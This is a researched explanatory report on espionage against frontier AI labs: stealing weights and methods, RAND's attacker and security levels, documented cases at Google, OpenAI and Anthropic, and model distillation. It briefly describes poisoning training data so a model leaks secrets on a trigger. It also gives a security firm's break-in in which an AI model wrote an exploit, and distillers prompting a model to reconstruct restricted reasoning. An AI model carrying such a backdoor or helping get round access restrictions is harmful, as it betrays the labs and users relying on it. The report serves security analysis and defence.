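# Espionage and Information Security at Frontier AI Labs

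## What do AI labs have that is worth stealing, and who would steal it?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop some of the most capable AI models in existence. The best known include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of what these companies own is information: finished models, the methods for making them, and knowledge of what is coming next. A spy can copy this information and leave every file in place. Information security means preventing such theft and keeping outsiders from damaging or altering what a lab has built.

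### The assets

The most obvious target is the model itself. To train a language model, a lab runs a vast amount of text through it on specialised chips and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes and expected them to grow. Labs mostly keep current sizes secret. Anthropic has not announced the size of its Mythos model, though one security researcher told Fortune (2026) that the company had implied it was many times larger than its Claude Opus model. Weights are stored mainly in data centres, on machines that train the model, serve customers or run experiments. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart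 (2025) said that some copies were still on researchers' own laptops, a practice that labs would probably phase out.

Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile, because researchers and engineers work with the models every day.

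To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (its basic structure), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights file. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs explains why weights are attractive to steal. The thief can also retrain the model for new purposes and remove its safety training. Labs have to guard unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

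Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. Examples include a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, and a trick that lets a finished model run on fewer chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, could leak in an overheard phone call, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

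Insights are scattered across code, design documents, slides, chat channels and people's heads. A small team may keep one to itself, but engineers and IT staff often need to know a technique before the lab can use it. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained far more usable.

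A lab's source code implements many of its insights. It is stored on developers' machines and in shared repositories and documentation tools, where much of the technical staff can access it. Someone who steals it gets methods that are nearly ready to use and learns how the lab's systems work, which helps in planning the next attack.

Training data are bulky (rumour put GPT-4's at more than 10 terabytes) but often less exclusive, since labs collect much of the text from public sources or buy it from dealers. The more distinctive material comes from people labs pay to converse with models and rate the replies. Collecting this material gave roughly 50,000 people access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to company figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors,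 not Anthropic, vetted them. Talking to the models did not let these people copy the weights, but they had more access than ordinary customers because the filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on their traffic.

Plans and executives' conversations are the smallest assets. A release date or an internal test result fits in a sentence and may pass through email, board papers and casual conversation. A rival who hears it learns how far ahead the lab is and which lines of research have worked, which can save months on dead ends. Labs also hold results that have little to do with building AI. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a significant threat to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials described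 the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes the worry that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An unpublished method of breaking encryption could be worth more to such a service than a chatbot.

Unlike model weights and training methods, computing power cannot be copied. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years. Labs own or rent the data centres that house their chips, and staff use accounts and keys to reach them over networks. An attacker who steals those credentials could run jobs at the lab's expense. This matters most to someone who lacks chips, since weights and training methods are of little use without them.

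### Theft, sabotage and secret alteration

Theft is a breach of confidentiality, in which someone learns or copies information they are not authorised to have. Sabotage damages the lab's ability to work, for example by wrecking a data centre's cooling or corrupting a training run so that months of computing are wasted. In a secret alteration, the attacker changes the training data or the weights so that the model behaves differently from how its developers believe it does.

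Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more as AI systems take over AI research. If each advance then speeds up the next, a setback of weeks could decide which country leads, and each side would have a reason to disrupt the other's work even if there were nothing left to steal. Even a hidden fault that makes training slightly less effective could waste a lot of work before anyone found it.

Theft and sabotage can also make each other easier. Thiergart points out that an attacker who knows a lab's methods can target sabotage more precisely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an attacker might poison training data so that the finished model gathers secrets and sends them out when it encounters a trigger. But both RAND studies deal almost entirely with theft, and their ratings don't measure whether a lab would detect tampering.

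### The attackers

States want military and economic advantage, and have intelligence services to pursue it. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Competitors want to skip expensive research. Insiders are people who misuse their legitimate access or whom others exploit. They may act for money, out of a grievance, or from conviction. For example, an employee might believe that a powerful model belongs to everyone, or to their own country. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company named nation-states, insiders, job applicants with false identities, and employees under outside pressure as threats in the filing for its stock-market listing.

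An attacker's motive is a poor guide to what it takes to stop them, so RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity, meaning the skill, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Who it covers | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing tools or access |
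| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools in place |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access |
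| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades |

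An OC4 operation is routine for a major power. By RAND's definition, the top states can each run more than 100 a year. According to press reports that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

Insiders are hard to place on the scale. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, but an employee who acts alone is a different problem from one whom an intelligence service has recruited, blackmailed or planted. Anthropic made this distinction in an earlier version of its security policy, excerpted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The policy covered activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees and broad, untargeted state programmes, but not sophisticated insiders or those under a state's control.

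AI is also blurring the classes of attacker. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. CyberScoop summarised the findings more starkly, saying that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. RAND measures attackers by human labour and money, so a criminal with $10,000 and a capable model may now belong in a higher class than the budget suggests. States still have advantages that a model cannot give a criminal, such as legal cover and decades of access to foreign telephone networks.

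For each class of attacker RAND defines a security level (SL), a standard of protection for model weights:

- An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs.
- An SL2 system can probably stop most professional opportunists, whose attacks are untargeted or of moderate effort.
- An SL3 system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions.
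- An SL5 system is one for which somebody could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

The wording is deliberately weaker for the higher levels because RAND's experts agreed much less about them than about the lower ones, on which there was broad agreement. A few experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and cooperation between government and industry, and OpenAI said that model security is among its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection.

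### Why a theft is not only the lab's problem

Companies usually decide for themselves how well to guard their secrets, since they bear the loss. The case for treating AI labs differently dates back to at least 2022. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, recalls in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he and the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim wrote a post that year on problems that information security might help solve. One was how to protect AI companies once states took an interest in them. Their concerns were largely a forecast at the time. They expected states' interest to grow with the military and economic value of AI, and they feared that theft would give powerful systems to less careful developers and add to the pressure on everyone to hurry.

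Suppose a security measure costs C and lowers the probability of a theft by d, and a theft would cost the lab L and everyone else H. The measure pays for itself for the lab only if d × L is greater than C, but it is worthwhile for society if d × (L + H) is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and others $45 billion, and a $400 million measure would lower its probability by two percentage points. The expected saving would be $100 million for the lab and $1 billion in total. A lab that considers only its own finances would therefore decline the measure, even though the total saving exceeds the cost.

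Better security can slow a lab down as well as costing it money. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, said that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access, steps that could slow the development of models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A lab may also lose less from a theft than it seems, because an intelligence agency that runs a copied model in secret doesn't take customers away, as a rival selling one would. The public may still have the most reason to fear theft by an intelligence agency.

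The size of H is open to dispute. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars has strong reasons of its own to prevent theft, and wider access to AI can do good as well as harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether the spread of general AI techniques is good or bad for society on balance, which they call highly contested. The argument is much stronger for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid than for one that writes slightly better prose.

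Theft also lets people use a model without the safeguards that safety rules require. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they will have in place at each level of model capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most such risk management is still voluntary. Theft would also undermine a legal requirement, because the safeguards largely depend on the lab running the model. Filters on the lab's servers block dangerous requests, and staff can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a thief can run a stolen copy elsewhere without any of these controls. When Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it therefore paired the filters with measures to protect the weights, though only against non-state attackers.

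A regulator cannot recall every copy of a stolen model. The nearest parallel is open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article on a Chinese developer of such models, cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely. The public at least knows about an open release and can prepare for misuse, whereas a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

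## What spying on AI labs is publicly known?

Outsiders learn about spying on AI labs from criminal trials, leaks to journalists, company statements, and security researchers who announce their own break-ins. Five episodes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2026 give some idea of how people get in and what they can reach, from chip designs to recordings of executives' meetings.

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

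In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. If both accounts are right, staff were discussing details of GPT-4 in channels open to every employee, and the hacker could collect them without getting further into the company's systems.

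Reuters did not name the hacker or explain how the person got in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the break-in. But Reuters did not link the hacker to China or any other government.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is much better documented, because prosecutors had to prove the theft in court. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential material on the chips, the software and the models. According to the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began copying files to a personal account on Google's cloud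 service on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors said that Ding, who already had access to Google's files, copied text from them into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Google's software for detecting confidential data leaving its network did not catch the converted files.

The files came to more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run AI models: its Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips it designs for itself), its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google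 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The convictions did not concern the weights of any model.

While Google was still paying him, Ding was building a career in China. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. That October he began a five-month stay in China, where he met investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as Zhisuan. He presented it at an investor conference in Beijing that November. One of its documents referred to experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform, which the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade".

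Google confronted Ding in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, an internal investigator questioned him after an alert about some uploads. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. That month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned, after booking a one-way ticket to Beijing. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at the office. Google learned of the investor presentation only after he resigned. The FBI then searched his house and his cloud account, and arrested him in March 2024.

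Prosecutors first charged Ding only with theft of trade secrets and later added economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each charge. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

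Ding's espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. They also pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads the judge focused on. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. There was also no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to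 make money off the Chinese government", according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. The fine was $25,000 according to Mint, but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity would deter others. Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen, and said a sentence without prison would not reflect how serious it was. In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret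 theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder in a San Francisco conference room where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials. The thumb-sized device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

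The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes the criminal complaint. The device was a small circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a workplace AI tool to find out where OpenAI's leaders met one another and outside partners. They also say that someone used an account associated with his wife to ask a chatbot about building and concealing a recorder.

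The room had no camera when the recorder was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan nearby. He had no authority to use the room. After finding the device, OpenAI installed a camera that, according to prosecutors, recorded him checking behind the television. The company said it had used its own AI to identify the employee, whom it dismissed and reported to the FBI. Alfozan and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer, William Pernik, said they had booked the trip beforehand.

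Prosecutors described a much larger loss than the first public accounts had suggested. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card and said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. About six weeks after those first accounts, on 23 November, prosecutors told the court that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". The prosecutors said he had transcribed some of the recordings with AI, sorted them by date and uploaded at least some to the file-sharing service Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be the terms of a confidential partnership between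 OpenAI and another company.

The recordings totaled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report on a *Financial Times* story. Prosecutors also said Alfozan had repeatedly looked up OpenAI's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. They alleged he was in contact with ministry representatives, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September. Reuters reported that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture in the kingdom.

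Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to its government, that he gave investigators access to his phone, and that he was an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Contact with officials also has an innocent explanation, because he belonged to a group of Saudi professionals in California who advised companies in Saudi Arabia. He had spoken openly of moving back there one day.

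The indictment of 27 October covers the interception of conversations but not trade-secret theft or economic espionage, so prosecutors can win without showing that anyone else heard a recording (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). A judge first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November the case came before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's trial, who questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Alfozan was out on bond by 25 November, Combs reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

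### Break-ins by security firms

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code. They began with OpenAI's public forum, which runs on software from an outside supplier, Discourse. On 23 July they found a flaw in how the software handled certain images and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way in, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

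The forum's server held login tokens, strings of characters that let users back into a service without retyping a password. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. Some of those employees' ChatGPT accounts could read the company's code on GitHub, a site that hosts software. The researchers could read a code repository called Monorepo by asking ChatGPT for its files. They proposed a harmless change to a documentation file to prove they had access, then stopped and told OpenAI.

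According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of being notified and paid $6,500 under its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. The researchers say they did not study or download the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes.

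People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that Monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights. OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. A hostile intruder with the same access could still have read valuable code. The operation took three specialists about two days, an effort close to OC2, RAND's class for professional opportunists. But a criminal could not simply have copied the method, because the researchers were using a less restricted version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals.

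Much less is known about the break-in at Anthropic. In late October 2026 another security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into the company's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the data accessed included some business contact details for customers and partners, as well as basic user account records. The statement, as Reuters reported it, leaves open whether Cathedral read the technical discussions. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters, and Reuters did not report how the firm got in.

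### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the 2026 cases do not add one. Ding took plans for chips and data centres, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. Hacktron's researchers reached code, and Anthropic has acknowledged only the exposure of contact and account records. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their answers, which does not require the weights. The Chinese government denies the accusation.

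Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers with a range of motives had targeted proprietary models and source code, and that they were "increasingly targeting AI assets", according to CNN. Copying a model is much harder than targeting one, because an intruder who gets into a lab's chat system still has to find the weights, gain access to them and move a very large file out unnoticed.

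Much therefore depends on how well labs would detect spying. OpenAI's statement that it had "no indications" of stolen weights in the Alfozan case describes what its investigators had found by mid-October, when the public did not yet know about the hundreds of audio files. The statement may be right about the weights, but it does not prove that nobody took them.

### What the known cases can and cannot show

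Both criminal cases are against insiders. Ding already had permission to read the files he took. Alfozan, if the allegations are true, was not allowed into the conference room, but his job gave him access to the building and an internal search tool. Firewalls would not have stopped either of them. But insiders are also the easiest suspects to prosecute, because their employer has logs of their accounts and footage of their movements, and they usually live where the police can arrest them. Someone who breaks in from abroad is harder to identify and may never be tried, so criminal trials probably make insiders look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

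Both the 2023 intrusion and Cathedral's account involve messaging tools. Chat systems are attractive to spies because people from many projects explain their work there in plain language, whereas code can take an expert weeks to understand. Workers also tend to write in chat as if they were talking, even though the system keeps a searchable archive of their messages.

Suppliers and shared logins give attackers more ways into a lab. Discourse's software ran a public forum, but OpenAI accepted the forum's login tokens elsewhere, so a flaw in that software became a way into the lab's code. Ding kept what he took in ordinary cloud storage, and prosecutors say Alfozan did the same. A lab cannot easily treat every upload to such a service as theft, because employees use similar services all day.

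AI assistants add a newer risk, because one that can search a company's files is useful to anyone who controls an employee's account. Hacktron's researchers read OpenAI's code by asking ChatGPT for it, and prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up documents about meetings with Saudi officials. Reuters noted that the density and complexity of OpenAI's main code store may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it.

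We can't tell from these cases how often theft happens. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may have only a log entry that looks like normal work, or no log at all. A theft becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. Ding's uploads continued for almost a year, and Google questioned him only after a later alert. If he had stopped in May 2023 and never pitched a company to investors, Google might not have caught him.

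Three known thefts would be about what one would expect from 6 thefts if each had a one in two chance of becoming public, or from 300 if each had a one in a hundred chance. The known cases alone are not enough to tell which total is closer, because estimating the chance of exposure would require knowing about the thefts that stayed hidden.

The same reasoning applies to the lack of any confirmed weight theft. If N thefts have happened, each with probability p of becoming public, the probability that none has become public is (1 − p)^N. With five thefts and p at 10%, that probability is about 59%, so the lack of confirmed cases would be unsurprising. With p at 50%, it falls to about 3%, and the lack of confirmed cases would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. There is reason to think p is higher for weights than for ideas, since the files are large and labs guard them more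 closely. But nobody outside the labs can quantify it, and the labs know only about the thefts they have detected.

The value of p also differs between attackers. An intelligence service plans for secrecy and can wait years before using what it takes, while Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's platform at a conference. The most capable attackers are therefore likely to be the most under-represented in the public record. Some discovered intrusions are also more likely to be disclosed than others. Hacktron's researchers, who had every reason to seek publicity, got in on about 25 July and announced it on 18 September. A lab that discovers a hostile intruder has reason to stay quiet, because disclosure could alarm customers and investors, and the authorities may want silence while they investigate.

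The known cases can also make spying look more common than it is. Hacktron was testing OpenAI's defences under the company's own bounty programme, so its entry should not count as espionage. Security firms gain customers by announcing dramatic break-ins, which is a reason to wait for detail before accepting Cathedral's version over Anthropic's. Governments also have motives to exaggerate. US officials presented Ding's conviction as a victory over Chinese state espionage, but the judge threw out that part of the verdict.

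## Can a rival copy a model by asking it questions?

A rival can copy many of a model's skills without obtaining its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains a new model on them. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. American labs and the US government accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A lab can't prevent this by cutting off all access to the model, because its customers pay to use it.

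### From prompts to a student model

The distiller starts with a language model that has learned the basics from a large body of text, picks a skill the model lacks, such as writing software, and writes thousands of prompts that call for that skill. Each prompt can look harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for an expert data analyst's findings, with the full reasoning. But tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of accounts suggest a distillation campaign.

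Next the distiller filters the answers, removing refusals and any mistakes it can find. It can often check code by running it.

Training then makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual measure of the student's error is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

where p is the probability the student gives to each token in turn. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, while one at 90% adds only 0.1. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring L down across the whole collection. Afterwards the student tends to handle similar problems as the teacher would, including problems that were not in the collection.

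A rival can also use the teacher model as a grader. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. In reinforcement learning, the student model generates its own answers and training favours those with high grades, so the student may learn solutions that the teacher never generated.

Anthropic said in an October 2026 post, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, that distillers most want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning contains every step. Labs therefore restrict access to the reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result may differ from the reasoning that produced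 the answer, but it is still a worked solution that can be used for training.

Distillation gives the student its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's, and the two models may differ in size and design. The student also doesn't learn skills that the prompts never call on. The teacher's answers don't reveal how the lab cleaned its data or trained the model, so a distiller has to collect new answers whenever a better teacher is released. Anthropic released a new model while another Chinese company, MiniMax, was running a campaign, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

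The copy is also unlikely to have the teacher's safeguards. The lab's filters run on its own servers, so the distiller doesn't get them, and neither does someone who steals the weights. The distiller can also delete refusals from the teacher's answers before training on them.

The answers themselves are cheap. A hypothetical distiller who collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would pay $480,000, excluding the cost of the prompts. Buying from a reseller who charges a tenth of the official price would cut that to $48,000.

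### Anthropic's accusations and the resale market

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding and using software tools. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and operating computers, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents.

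A model can learn a lot from even 150,000 good examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek published small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its own R1 model.

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published plans. Outsiders cannot check these findings, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. But OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected answers from OpenAI's models, according to the legal site Just Security.

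Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there often go through what Chinese developers call transfer stations. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, these are overseas servers that pass customers' requests on to Anthropic, and their operators typically charge a tenth of the official price. Operators spread the traffic over many accounts and replace those that Anthropic bans. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some middlemen recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

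Most kinds of customer at a transfer station are not copying a model. Lawfare lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among them. Operators mix these customers' requests with those of distillers, so the size of a network is a poor measure of how much distillation goes through it.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describe the accusations against each company.

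| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, used in training R1 and V3; targets included reasoning and legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Campaigns since mid-2025; used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at customer service and multi-step tasks |
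| MiniMax | Used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model; tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Used pools of employee accounts in late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model at coding |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning |

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated it. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

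The agencies also called the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The dates also cast doubt on this criticism. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or Grok 4 existed, so answers from those models can only have gone into later versions. A campaign that began in late 2024 also had little time to shape the original V3, though it may have started earlier than the agencies know.

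### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

CyberScoop quotes the advisory as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development strategy. If so, cutting off the supply of answers should hurt them badly.

There is some evidence that American labs' safeguards can delay a rival's model. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the safeguards becoming more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did not immediately comment.

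The same article shows how much Moonshot depends on chips. The company reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. A company whose models came mainly from copied answers would need less computing power than that suggests. Still, collecting answers and training on them also takes chips, so copying and computing power overlap as explanations.

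Chinese companies have also done original research. In papers from February and May 2024, before the alleged campaigns began, DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running. Researchers elsewhere have since adopted the reinforcement learning method. Neither idea could have come from a rival's answers, which don't show how the rival's model works inside. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (another word for weights), and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

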